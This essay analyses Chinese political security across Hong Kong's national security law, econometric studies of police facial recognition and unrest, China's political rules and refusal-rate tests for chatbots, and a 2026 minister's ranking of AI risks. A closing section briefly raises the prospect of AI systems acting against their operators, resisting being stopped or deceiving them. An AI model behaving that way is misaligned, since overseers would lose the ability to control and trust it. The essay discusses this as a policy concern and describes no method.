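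Many residents were glad to see the violence of 2019 end. But the pandemic stopped most of the protests before the law took effect, so the law deserves less credit for the decline in protests in 2020 than Beijing gives it. It does much more to explain why the marches did not resume after the ban on gatherings ended.

Critics mainly object to what the law punishes. ChinaFile's *New Data Show Hong Kong's National Security Arrests Follow a Pattern* (2021) counted more than 90 arrests in the law's first nine months and concluded that most of those arrested had apparently only criticised the government peacefully. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a civil rights treaty that still binds Hong Kong, urged the city to repeal the law and stop using it in the meantime. Britain calls the law a breach of the Joint Declaration, which China's foreign ministry said in 2017 was a historical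 document with no practical significance.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because an index of economic freedom doesn't measure whether a newspaper can criticise the Party. The listings and the prison sentences are both real, and suggest that a government can crush an opposition while keeping a stock exchange busy.

### What Beijing did once it doubted its control

China's leaders tried less drastic measures first. They let Lam withdraw her extradition bill, kept the army's local garrison in its barracks and relied on the Hong Kong police for almost a year. They wrote a law of their own only after democrats had won the district elections.

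China's leaders also knew some of what they stood to lose by passing the law. On 29 May 2020, a day after the legislature's decision and a month before the law passed, President Trump announced that he would begin ending Hong Kong's special treatment. The Standing Committee passed the law anyway. It is unclear what the leaders expected to lose from the consultancy raids of 2023, so of the cases so far, this is the clearest in which they accepted a known loss to protect political control.

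China's leaders may not have thought they were risking much, since Hong Kong's economy had fallen from about 18 percent of the size of the mainland's in 1997 to less than 3 percent by 2020. They also protected what made the city useful, including free movement of capital, a currency tied to the dollar, common-law courts for business disputes, and an internet without the mainland's blocks on foreign sites. This suggests that they wanted to control the city's politics and were content to leave much else alone.

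More than political security was at stake. Some protesters wanted independence, which almost any government would resist, and nobody in Hong Kong could have overthrown the Party in Beijing. But the authorities also imprisoned people for planning to vote down a budget, which they would have had little reason to do if secession had been the only problem.

### After the opposition had gone

ChinaFile's *Three Years in, Hong Kong's National Security Law* (2023) describes how, by the spring of 2022, the opposition parties were in ruins and the best-known democrats were in custody or abroad. Hong Kong is therefore a small test of the idea that rulers relax once they feel secure.

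Arrests slowed over time. ChinaFile counted a total of 227 by the end of 2022 (*National Security Law-Related Arrests in Hong Kong*, 2023) and 286 a year later (*Updates to Our Database of Arrests*, 2024). Together with the ministry's figure of 394, these counts imply about ten arrests a month at first, six or seven until the end of 2022, five in 2023 and four since then. The ministry may count cases slightly differently, but the slowdown is clear.

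The courts have sometimes ruled against the government too. In March 2025 the top court quashed the convictions of Alliance members who had refused to give information to the police, and another court later overturned a fraud conviction against Lai. The security minister, Chris Tang, has offered a priority review to some of the more than 7,000 people arrested in 2019 but never charged, if they show remorse and a sense of national identity.

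However, the authorities have also pursued smaller offences. In 2023 three people went to prison for selling self-published books about the protests. Police arrested others for wearing a T-shirt with a protest slogan or sharing the protest anthem. ChinaFile's *Updates to Our Database of Arrests* (2024) also records arrests for paying to subscribe to exiled politicians' online accounts. Fewer arrests may simply mean that fewer people dare to risk arrest.

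The laws have also become stricter. Hong Kong followed its 2024 ordinance with two sets of rules in 2025 to support the mainland's security office, and with wider implementation rules in March 2026. In June 2026 the chief executive gained the power to certify a case as involving national security at any stage, even for acts before 2020 (Ma (2026), in *National security certification power won't affect appeals*). The justice secretary says this makes the law clearer. The same month, the top court upheld a ban on urging people to boycott elections (Wong (2026), in *Hong Kong's top court rejects challenge to law*). Tang promises to keep refining the security laws, and cites "soft resistance" and new technology among the threats.

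There has also been no amnesty. In September 2026 Cardinal Joseph Zen, 94, lost an appeal against his conviction for failing, with others, to register a fund for arrested protesters, according to ABC News' *Hong Kong court upholds convictions of Cardinal Joseph Zen and others* (2026). In November the top court refused to hear an appeal by one of 12 people convicted over the 2019 storming of the legislature (The Witness' *7.1立會暴動案｜王宗堯申終極上訴許可被拒 終院指無合理給予許可的理由* (2026)).

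Joshua Wong, a famous teenage activist who became one of the 47, expected to leave prison in January 2027, but in November 2026 he received another ten years for colluding with foreign forces and has appealed, according to ABC News' *Joshua Wong appeals his 10-year prison term* (2026). He had written from prison that he reposted other people's messages and urged foreign companies to consider cutting ties with the police, and that he now thought his judgement had been wrong.

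One explanation for the continued controls is that officials still feel threatened, since exiles continue to lobby foreign governments and many people who voted for democrats in 2019 still live in the city. Another is that Hong Kong now has a police department, a team of prosecutors and a special fund devoted to national security, and security agencies rarely report that their work is finished. Either would keep controls tight after the original danger had passed. The law is also only six years old, and Beijing might yet relax the controls.

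Neighbouring Macau never had protests on this scale, and its opposition was always small. Yet in November 2026 a court there sentenced Au Kam San, a veteran democratic politician, to more than 12 years for subversion and other offences after a closed trial that lasted a few days, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in *More action against Jimmy Lai* (biglychee, 2026). The authorities have released almost no details of what he did, so outsiders can't judge how much of a threat he posed.

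## Facial recognition purchases after local protests

Police forces in mainland China make thousands of equipment purchases, and the Ministry of Finance keeps a database of the contracts, so researchers can check whether police buy more AI after local unrest than they otherwise would. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that they do. The study is the best statistical evidence that fear of unrest drives the Chinese state's use of AI. It also suggests that these purchases made Chinese AI companies more inventive, so the Party may not always have to choose between security and development.

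### Matching contracts to unrest

The four economists began with 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that made facial recognition software. They found 28,023 contracts between these companies and public security bodies, a category that covers police, border control, political-legal commissions and some "smart city" offices. In one August 2018 contract, a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the whole province.

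The data on unrest came from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. It contained 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter of these events were protests, such as demonstrations. The largest group was threats, for example to boycott something.

The economists compared each prefecture (a city and its surrounding counties) with itself over time, after allowing for national trends. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events), police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations (about 0.7 of a contract) in the next quarter. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. The average number of events was only 2.4, so police can't have responded much to a single small protest. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest and fell back soon afterwards, which suggests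 that police were reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

A booming city might attract both angry workers and AI vendors, so a link between protests and AI purchases wouldn't show that one caused the other. The economists therefore used the weather to find unrest that depended partly on luck. Suppose workers in two cities are equally angry on a day when protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, and a thunderstorm hits one of the cities. The protest there may never happen, for a reason unrelated to the city's economy or police budget. The economists used an algorithm to select the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest. Weather alone predicted it poorly, but weather on days with unrest elsewhere predicted it much better.

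By this method, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest increased police purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The true effect is probably closer to 0.24. The algorithm splits the data at random, and 0.24 was the median result when the economists tried 100 different random starting points. It is also close to the result of the simple comparison, so the direction of the effect looks reliable.

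Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs. Wages make up most of the police budget, so the savings could be important. According to CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, unrest did not affect purchases of facial recognition for purposes other than public security, so cities were not buying more technology of every kind.

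Most of the buyers were local governments. CSIS points out that local officials' careers depend on preventing unrest, and that agencies that don't spend their whole budget risk getting less the next year. The purchases therefore reflect what Beijing rewards officials for, and may be better evidence of its priorities than a speech. But many police forces, including some in democracies, would want better cameras after a riot over unpaid wages. The economists acknowledge that they couldn't observe political motives and inferred them from the timing of the contracts.

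### Did the purchases reduce unrest?

Cities buy police AI when they have unrest, so comparing cities that have a lot of it with cities that have little would not show whether it reduces unrest. The economists tested whether weather that favours protest led to less unrest in places whose police already had more AI than in places whose police had less. The table shows what happened when a prefecture had one standard deviation more of each listed item before the weather turned favourable.

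| What the prefecture had more of | Effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest |
|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | Smaller by about a quarter |
| Police facial recognition and cameras together | Smaller by at least half |
| Cameras alone | No clear change |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies | No clear change |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | No clear change |

The last two rows test rival explanations. If the explanation were that well-run cities bought more technology and also had fewer protests, facial recognition in hospitals and schools should have seemed to reduce protests too. If it were a crackdown after earlier unrest, good weather should have increased protests less in places with more past unrest.

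The main estimate, that police AI dampened surges in unrest by a quarter, is less precise than the summary suggests. It only just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, and narrowly misses it in some versions of the calculation. It also doesn't measure the overall level of unrest. In a three-month period with average weather, a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI had only about 0.15 fewer events. That figure probably understates the effect, because police bought the technology where they had trouble, but it is no evidence that facial recognition had come close to ending protest.

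### Software for police stations and shops

When a company won its first government contract from the police in a place with above-median unrest, it released about 10 more software products over the next two years than it otherwise would have, a 49 percent increase. About five of the additional products were for commercial customers, such as shops that wanted to recognise their visitors. Before the contracts, the winners had not been releasing software faster than other companies.

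The most likely reason is access to data. A start-up can't film a city's streets, but a police contract may give it access to millions of faces, and it can use what it learns from them in a product for supermarkets. Companies with police contracts also wrote more software for storing and handling data, as one would expect if they had suddenly received a lot of it. According to CSIS, companies bid more often, and at lower prices, for the contracts that offer the most data.

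Some of the benefit may have come simply from the money. The economists compared companies that won police contracts with companies that won contracts from other public bodies in the same restless places. The police suppliers released nearly 10 more products, but after the economists adjusted for company and contract size, the gap fell to four and could have been due to chance. They argue that this adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure, because large contracts are one way police demand helps a company. That is reasonable, but it remains unclear how much the data contributed.

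Counting products is also a crude way to measure innovation. The economists call most of the products small inventions, and the program that sorted software by customer was right about 72 percent of the time. Winning a police contract made a company 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, but this estimate is based on very few cases, because only about 1 percent of the companies with such contracts exported anything.

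### Repression and growth as allies

Police spending on facial recognition worked like an industrial subsidy, whereas security measures hindered business in the cases of DiDi and the consultancies. Unrest led police to buy facial recognition, the purchases helped companies to improve it, and better software gave the police more reason to buy it. Beraja and colleagues suggest that this loop could keep an autocracy stable and innovative. They add that rulers who need AI companies for political control have a reason not to seize those companies' profits, which removes one of the usual obstacles to innovation under a dictatorship.

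Similar loops exist elsewhere. American military research helped to create the internet, and the economists see a parallel in Soviet aerospace. Fear of unrest contributed to the process by leading to more police contracts, but the process does not require it. Contracts in places with little recent unrest helped companies' commercial work almost as much as contracts in places with more, so software bought to catch burglars would probably have had much the same benefit.

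The economists found no sign that other facial recognition companies were worse off, but they couldn't observe effects outside that field. For example, an engineer who spent two years improving face matching for the police might otherwise have worked on medical software. Police use of facial recognition also had diplomatic consequences. According to CSIS, the United States put several leading Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist after evidence emerged that police in Xinjiang were using the technology against Uyghurs.

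These purchases show that the fear of unrest changes what officials buy, even when nobody in Beijing orders a particular purchase. They can't show that political security outranks growth, because local officials could pursue both at once. The economists also do not claim that AI accounts for most of China's stability, or that repression accounts for most of its AI.

### More arrests, less welfare

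Residents may fare worse than AI companies. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) describes a ruler who can't tell committed opponents from mildly discontented people. The ruler has to keep nearly everyone content, for instance with welfare payments, so that the mildly discontented don't join the opponents. With surveillance, the ruler can find and arrest the committed opponents instead, which costs less.

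Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police programme that began with population databases, internet monitoring and identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had apparently finished this first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. From 2006, counties in those early prefectures increased their public security spending more than the others did. Xu's main estimate of the difference is 11.6 percent, and a more cautious method gives 3.6 percent.

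The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared arrests in those counties with arrests elsewhere, using 4,531 detentions from a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners. The cameras led to about 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. These figures exclude people whom the police only warned or followed.

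Welfare spending grew more slowly in the counties that had the early databases. By 2007 they were spending about 29 million yuan more a year on security than they otherwise would have, and about 31 million less on welfare. Support for farming also grew more slowly, but education spending didn't clearly change. After the cameras arrived, pilot counties had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than Xu would have expected, though the numbers of welfare centres and school pupils hardly changed.

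The evidence on arrests is stronger than the evidence on welfare. Xu identified the early prefectures from a list of police bureaus that won awards for their work on the project, and good or ambitious police forces may differ from others in many ways. The spending figures end in 2007, only two years after the first phase. Xu also uses harvests as a measure of public goods, and finds that grain output was about 5 percent lower in the counties with cameras. Street cameras seem unlikely to have caused this. The pilot counties may have been turning farmland into suburbs faster than their neighbours, although Xu adjusted for the size of local farming and industry.

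The Party's doctrine rules out, in principle, a gain in the Party's security at the people's expense. If Xu is right, the study is a rare measurement of such a gain, in which pensioners are left poorer because a county that can find its critics more easily spends less on pensions.

By 2017, the pilot counties had no more political prisoners than the other counties. The police may already have arrested most of the activists they could find, or activists may have learned to hide, and Xu couldn't tell which.

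### Protests the news missed

Both halves of the argument about facial recognition and unrest depend on news reports from a country that censors its news. The economists reply that China's censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that counts from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster, are very similar to theirs. They also got much the same results when they analysed protests, demands and threats separately, although some of these are more sensitive than others. But police who get better at recognising faces may also get better at finding people who film protests, in which case some of the apparent fall in unrest would be a fall in reporting.

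The main analysis also provides little evidence about Xinjiang, where surveillance has been harshest. It covers only contracts signed by prefectures, and the regional government signed almost 40 percent of the police AI contracts there.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer study presented at a sociology conference in August 2026, avoids some of these problems by covering far more protests, 136,330 in all, each with a location. It also used a program to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images. Cities whose governments had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense, while cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total. These results agree closely with the earlier study, which is encouraging because the data are so different. However, a link between purchases and fewer protests is weaker evidence of cause than the weather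 method.

The street-view images can also be used to test for displacement, in which surveillance moves protests without preventing them. The most heavily watched spots had fewer protests within 200 metres of the cameras and perhaps more between 200 and 400 metres away, so some protesters seem to have moved a short distance. Facial recognition is harder to escape by moving, because police can use it to identify organisers before a protest begins. But neither study rules out longer moves. If petitioners took their complaint to the provincial capital instead, their home city would appear calmer.

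### Grid workers with tracked phones

Police who buy facial recognition often buy other things at the same time. Beraja and colleagues controlled for police hiring and got nearly the same result. But grid workers, who are not police officers, do much of the daily surveillance in China, so police hiring figures would miss them.

Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, has studied how cities supervise grid workers. The workers must carry phones that track their movements and must send live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Using a dataset of 51,611 contracts, Zhang found that protests became less frequent in cities that monitored their workers digitally, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). If the same cities were also buying facial recognition, some of the effect that the economists attribute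 to AI may have come from grid workers who could no longer skip their rounds.

Human agents still seem to matter. Guo (2024), *Under Watchful Eyes*, found that cameras and agents both reduced protests, but that only adding agents made complaints less likely to turn into unrest. The finding on cameras conflicts with the other two studies, possibly because researchers measure cameras and protests in different ways. Many neighbourhoods score agents out of ten each month. An agent who doesn't visit a person on the watch list loses one point, and an agent who lets a complaint grow into collective action loses up to five. Unlike cameras, agents can promise an angry tenant that someone will look into the matter, or warn him privately about what will happen if he keeps complaining.

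### Whether the effect lasts

People may also get used to surveillance. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan 2025) used two pilot surveillance projects as a natural experiment and found that people followed everyday rules more closely at first, but that the effect faded as they reassessed the risk of breaking them. This may not apply to protests, since someone who has stopped worrying about a fine for jaywalking may still fear prison. Still, the fading fits the disappearance of the gap in political arrests by 2017.

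In theory, surveillance could even encourage dissent. In Nandong's mathematical model in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, a government that watches its citizens also gives them an opportunity to coordinate, which can lead to more protest if they have public information to rely on. No Chinese evidence so far suggests that this happens often enough to outweigh deterrence.

Surveillance has done the Party little political damage so far. Guo reports that Chinese respondents are among the most supportive of government surveillance in the World Values Survey, and that a message about cameras helping to care for old people and children raised support by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. People may be cautious about criticising the government in a survey, and ethnic minority regions were poorly represented. Support also depends on what people think surveillance is for. Chen and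 Zhan's *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025) reports survey experiments with more than 2,000 people, in which support fell when respondents knew the aim of surveillance was repression. The Party therefore has good reason to present surveillance as a way to find lost children and catch burglars, and to say little about its use against petitioners.

### An older technology

These findings concern older technology. The contracts that Beraja and colleagues studied end in 2019, before today's language models existed, and Xu's data end in 2007 for spending and 2017 for arrests. CSIS adds that contract data for all of 2019 and later years could not be retrieved, so it is hard to repeat the work for the pandemic, when local governments needed to monitor nearly everyone.

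Facial recognition can identify people in a square, but it can't read a petition, judge whether the writer is likely to organise others, or draft a reply. The police who bought it still needed desk staff to interpret the results and officers on the street to act on them. Chinese police now also use language models and predictive platforms, which can take over some of the desk work. None of these studies measures how that affects protest.

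## Political rules for chatbots and the 2026 state security warning about AI

Unlike police cameras, chatbots supply information to the public, and their developers can't predict exactly what they will write. That is awkward for the Party, which supervises newspapers, schoolbooks and social media. In April 2023, less than five months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The leadership also wanted a strong AI industry, so the revisions to that draft indicate which demands it would drop to help the industry grow and which it would keep.

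### What changed between April and July 2023

The regulator and six other agencies issued the final rules in July, and they took effect on 15 August. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, call them China's first binding regulation on generative AI. Three months was an unusually quick turnaround, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023). The newsletter Pekingnology translated the final text and published a comparison with the draft. The main differences are these:

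| Subject | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values"; no subversion of state power, no separatism | Kept, with harm to the "national image" added |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to make output more accurate |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months | Retrain it, with no deadline, and report to the regulator |
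| Users | Check their real identities; don't profile them | Neither requirement |
| Security review | Every service for the public | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Use inside companies and laboratories | No clear exemption | Exempt |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan | No specific amounts; other laws apply |

The core socialist values are an official list of twelve that includes democracy and freedom as well as patriotism and harmony, but in practice the Party decides what they require. The political duties did ease slightly for companies. The ban on "subversion" became a ban on inciting it, and a vague clause about content that might disturb economic or social order was removed. Otherwise the list of forbidden political content grew, while nearly all the non-political duties became lighter.

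Some of the draft was impossible to obey, because language models sometimes invent facts and no company could have guaranteed that everything its chatbot wrote was true. Other changes probably had more to do with the economy, which was recovering from the pandemic more slowly than the government had hoped. Officials had just signalled the end of a long crackdown on technology companies and wanted them to invest. The agencies that signed the final rules included the planning agency and the science ministry, as the Library of Congress notes, and promoting growth is part of both agencies' work. The final text gives "equal importance to development and security", a phrase that Davis Wright Tremaine's *China issues generative AI regulations* (2023) cites as an example of the softer tone.

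The law firm Cooley, in *China issues measures on generative artificial intelligence services* (2023), highlights the removal of the identity check and the limit on profiling. The Party gave up little with either change. Chinese phone numbers are already registered to real names, so the police could still trace most users, and the limit on profiling had protected users from companies.

Under the new threshold, a service needs a security review if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力), regardless of how powerful its model is. A chatbot with ten million users would need a review even if it were mediocre. A laboratory could build a system that wrote dangerous computer viruses without coming under these rules, though other laws might apply.

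### How a chatbot passes

Companies must pass a government security review and register before they launch an AI service for the public, as Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, explains. A national standard from 2025 turns the political duties into percentages. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party’s AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, describe the main requirements:

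| What the company checks | What it must achieve |
|---|---|
| Each source of training data | No more than 5 percent "illegal or undesirable" information |
| At least 4,000 items from each body of training data, by hand | At least 96 percent acceptable (98 percent with automated sampling) |
| 1,000 random questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95 percent refused |
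| Questions the model should answer | Less than 5 percent refused |

The question bank has to cover 31 categories of risk. They fall into five groups: breaches of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, invasions of privacy, and false or unreliable information.

Because of the limit on refusals, a company can't pass by building a chatbot that declines to discuss politics or history, since that chatbot would also refuse neutral questions about Chinese history and culture. The company therefore has to teach its model which questions to answer and what to say in response. The answers may matter more to readers than the refusals do, because someone who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing.

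The standard also lets a model pass if it answers one in twenty of the questions it should refuse, or gives 100 unacceptable answers in a test of 1,000. This tolerance fits a government that wants a minimum level of political security better than one that wants as much as it can get. The regulator can still punish a company whose model passed if one of those answers causes a scandal. Companies also have to police their customers, for instance by suspending the accounts of people who keep entering forbidden prompts.

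In 2024 Fudan University and a state standards institute released a set of sample questions for these tests. One asks how to plan a peaceful demonstration. Another reads, "How can citizens criticise government policy without breaking the law?" The set lists both under breaches of socialist values. Ryan and colleagues conclude that China defines AI safety through ideological conformity. That describes much of the test but not all of it, since a European regulator would recognise the categories for privacy and discrimination. Including a question also doesn't prove that a model must refuse it, and an answer that told the citizen to write to the mayor's complaints line might well pass.

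Developers can't anticipate everything users will ask. Chinese engineers anonymously told the magazine Initium Media that the work was like Whac-a-Mole, because trainers have to keep guessing which new euphemisms will get past the filters. Critics of Xi have long compared him to Winnie-the-Pooh, and Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, ended the conversation when a user asked it to draw a yellow bear in a red shirt.

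### Rules added since 2023

Later rules have mostly dealt with fraud, personal rights and vulnerable users. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and with hidden marks in the file. On 7 September 2026 China's top court published guidance for disputes over AI. Under it, making a recognisable digital double of a person without consent violates that person's rights, and a company is liable if it ignores a victim's request to stop its chatbot from generating defamatory material. In an article carried by Xinhua, the legal scholar Zou describes the guidance and points out that European transparency rules for AI took effect in August 2026 and that more than 30 American states have laws on political deepfakes, so China is not alone in regulating this.

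The amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for operators whose negligence has especially serious consequences. The 2023 draft set a maximum fine of 100,000 yuan, though for different offences.

Interim measures also cover human-like AI services, such as companions for children and old people. In an essay on the Hunan news site Red Net, scholars describe these measures as a way to protect vulnerable groups. They also argue that a comprehensive AI law should make "ideological security" one of its main aims, and that regulators should treat ideology as a high-risk area, like finance. This is only a proposal, but it suggests how easily the political duties of 2023 could move into a permanent law.

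That law has been slow to arrive, although the State Council put it on its legislative plan in 2023, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official of the planning agency, promised safety standards for every stage of a model's life, from data to retirement. He also promised companies transition periods, guidance to reduce compliance costs, and "sandboxes" where they can test products under lighter rules, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). In return, developers would have to disclose safety incidents and vulnerabilities. This resembles the bargain of July 2023, when the government eased the rules for industry but kept the political ones.

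### What the models do with a sensitive photograph

Several teams have found that Chinese models refuse questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square, Xinjiang and Xi himself, or answer them with propaganda. Ryan and colleagues tested whether the same happens with pictures. They showed 200 images to four Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, Baidu's Ernie 4.5 VL, Zhipu's GLM 4.5V and DeepSeek VL2) and two American ones (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Of the images, 160 covered twelve sensitive topics, including Falun Gong (a banned spiritual movement), Tibet and the Hong Kong protests, and the other 40 served as controls.

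Each model had to describe the image in a few sentences and explain its likely context and meaning. The researchers asked in English, in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland and in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and ran every test three times. They also used two models through different hosting companies, which let them separate what a model had learned from the filters its owner had added.

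Qwen answered fewer than 30 percent of the prompts with sensitive images through Alibaba's international service. Through an American host, it answered 98 percent in English, 80 percent in simplified Chinese and 65 percent in traditional Chinese. So most of the refusals came from Alibaba's filters, but some seem to come from the model itself, and these were at least ten times as common in Chinese as in English. GLM answered no prompts about Party leaders or Uyghur protests when hosted by its developer in Singapore, but answered almost every prompt through an American host.

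Alibaba's filters were also crude. Qwen answered only 85 percent of the prompts in a control group made up largely of foreign protests, such as Black Lives Matter marches and the Indian farmers' protest of 2020. When run by an American host, it answered all of them. Alibaba apparently decided it was safer to block pictures of protest in general. This is to be expected when a company faces punishment for letting too much through and only mild trouble for blocking too much.

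Ernie and DeepSeek answered nearly every prompt, so a count of refusals would make them look uncensored. The researchers looked for slant by counting words. When the images concerned Tiananmen, the Chinese models tended to leave out terms such as "crackdown" and "reform", and Ernie, GLM and Qwen wrote more about order and unity. When Ernie was shown a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London, it mentioned the group's persecution if asked in English, but told the user to "consciously resist the infiltration of cults" if asked in simplified Chinese.

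Word counts are a rough tool. DeepSeek VL2 is a small model with limited reasoning ability, and the researchers think it may have missed the meaning of some pictures rather than avoided it. ChatGPT's answers also contained a good deal of cautious language. A second method, which converted answers into numbers to measure how much they differed in meaning, could miss important differences. Qwen was given a graph of infant deaths during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign. Its Chinese answer attributed the deaths to famine and a shortage of medicine, while its English answer attributed them to forced collectivisation and impossible quotas and said these policies had killed millions. The two answers were only 0.08 apart on a scale from 0 (nearly identical) to 1 (no overlap).

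The study has other limits. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for it. The researchers couldn't use services hosted in mainland China, because these require a Chinese phone number or a business account, so they didn't measure what most Chinese users see. Companies have since released newer models. The researchers also picked images they expected to cause trouble, so the refusal rates are almost no guide to ordinary use, such as getting help with a spreadsheet, where people may never notice that the model has political rules.

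### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long article on AI in the internet regulator's magazine. It matters because it shows how the Party's main intelligence service ranks the dangers. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises the article in English, and the Chinese text of the passage on risks gives more detail. Chen lists six, in this order:

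| Order | What AI affects | Where Chen sees the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | "Hostile forces" use deepfakes and fake accounts to spread political rumours |
| 2 | Cybersecurity | New American models find software flaws and can chain attacks together |
| 3 | Secrets and data | Foreign spies profile people; Chinese users feed sensitive data to foreign AI |
| 4 | The balance of technology | "Relevant countries" restrict exports and monopolise standards |
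| 5 | Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility, outdated laws |
| 6 | Warfare | Algorithms help armies to find and strike targets |

On the first of these, he writes that AI in the wrong hands "directly threatens" China's political, institutional and ideological security. Institutional security (制度安全) here means the safety of the socialist system, so all three terms concern the Party's rule. He puts these threats ahead of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which could cut off electricity or water.

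The order could partly reflect habit, since official lists in China usually begin with politics, but Chen also justifies it by the scale of AI use. By his count, more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, and models were processing over 140 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In the past, anyone who wanted to flood Chinese social media with hostile comments had to pay people to write them, and censors could look for repeated phrases. A language model can write a million different comments for very little money. The passage does not describe any particular foreign campaign of this kind, so it is hard to tell how much of the threat has already appeared.

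But the same technology also helps the censors. Ryan and colleagues report that AI now handles much of online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. After reading more than 100 job advertisements for censors, they concluded that companies still need people to make cultural and political judgements. Whether AI strengthens or weakens the Party's control of speech depends on which side gains more, which Chen doesn't assess.

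Foreign rivals appear throughout his list. He names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that cyberattacks are changing, though, as Martin points out, he doesn't accuse anyone of using either against China. On warfare, he cites the conflict between Israel, the United States and Iran. Social governance is the only heading under which he dwells on faults in AI itself, such as decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible.

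Chen's remedies, as summarized, would increase supervision of AI without slowing the technology down. He wants better coordination between government departments, stricter security reviews, a national platform to monitor AI risks and issue early warnings, and laws covering research, development and use. He also wants more work on chips, software and the basic principles of AI, so that China depends less on other countries.

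Much of the article is about developing AI quickly. In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls AI a strategic industry and tells officials that innovation is the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". A minister whose job is to find threats could easily have asked for security to be more than a minimum. His wording suggests that the leadership had already decided on rapid development.

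The day before Chen's warning, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued that AI was outpacing its safeguards and proposed that companies and democracies coordinate. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, observes that Chen didn't mention such calls and that he sees AI's risks mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and rivalry. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, likewise finds that the Party worries most about losing political control.

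### AI that escapes human control

Chen's six risks do not include the possibility that an AI system might act against the people who run it and resist their attempts to stop it. Many researchers and some heads of American AI companies consider this the gravest danger. The omission is not evidence that Chinese leaders ignore it, because Chen runs an intelligence service, and intelligence services look for human enemies.

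Other Chinese officials have raised this concern for years. In October 2023 Beijing published its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (中国网信网, 2023), which warns of "unpredictable risks" and asks developers to keep AI under human control at all times. The initiative also expresses the political fear, as its Chinese text, published by 安全内参, opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' "social systems".

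At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi asked, "When machines begin to think, how should humans live with them?", according to People's Daily. Xinhua reports that he called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for better measures against loss of control. He also compared AI to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily.

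The internet regulator was more specific in a new version of its AI safety framework, released a day after Chen's article appeared in the regulator's magazine. Martin reports that this version concentrates on robots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and lists loss of control as a core risk. Unlike the political rules for chatbots, which are binding, the framework is guidance, so companies can't be fined for ignoring it.

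It isn't always clear what Chinese writers mean by losing control of AI. In a *People's Daily* essay of 1 December 2026, which Xinhua also carried, the head of a provincial academy lists "system loss of control" and malicious use as dangers to public safety. For high-risk systems he recommends close monitoring, audit records and human backup. These are sensible precautions against a rogue agent, but also against a faulty one or a dishonest operator.

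The official formula that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" is similarly ambiguous. A Chinese official could call a model uncontrollable because it might deceive its operators, because an American company could switch it off, or because it might insult Xi. "Controllable" is just as broad in the National Security Law. A promise to keep AI under human control also doesn't specify which people will control it.

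In diplomacy, Xi has stressed the concern about AI that other governments share. At the White House in September 2026, he said that the two biggest AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI safety.

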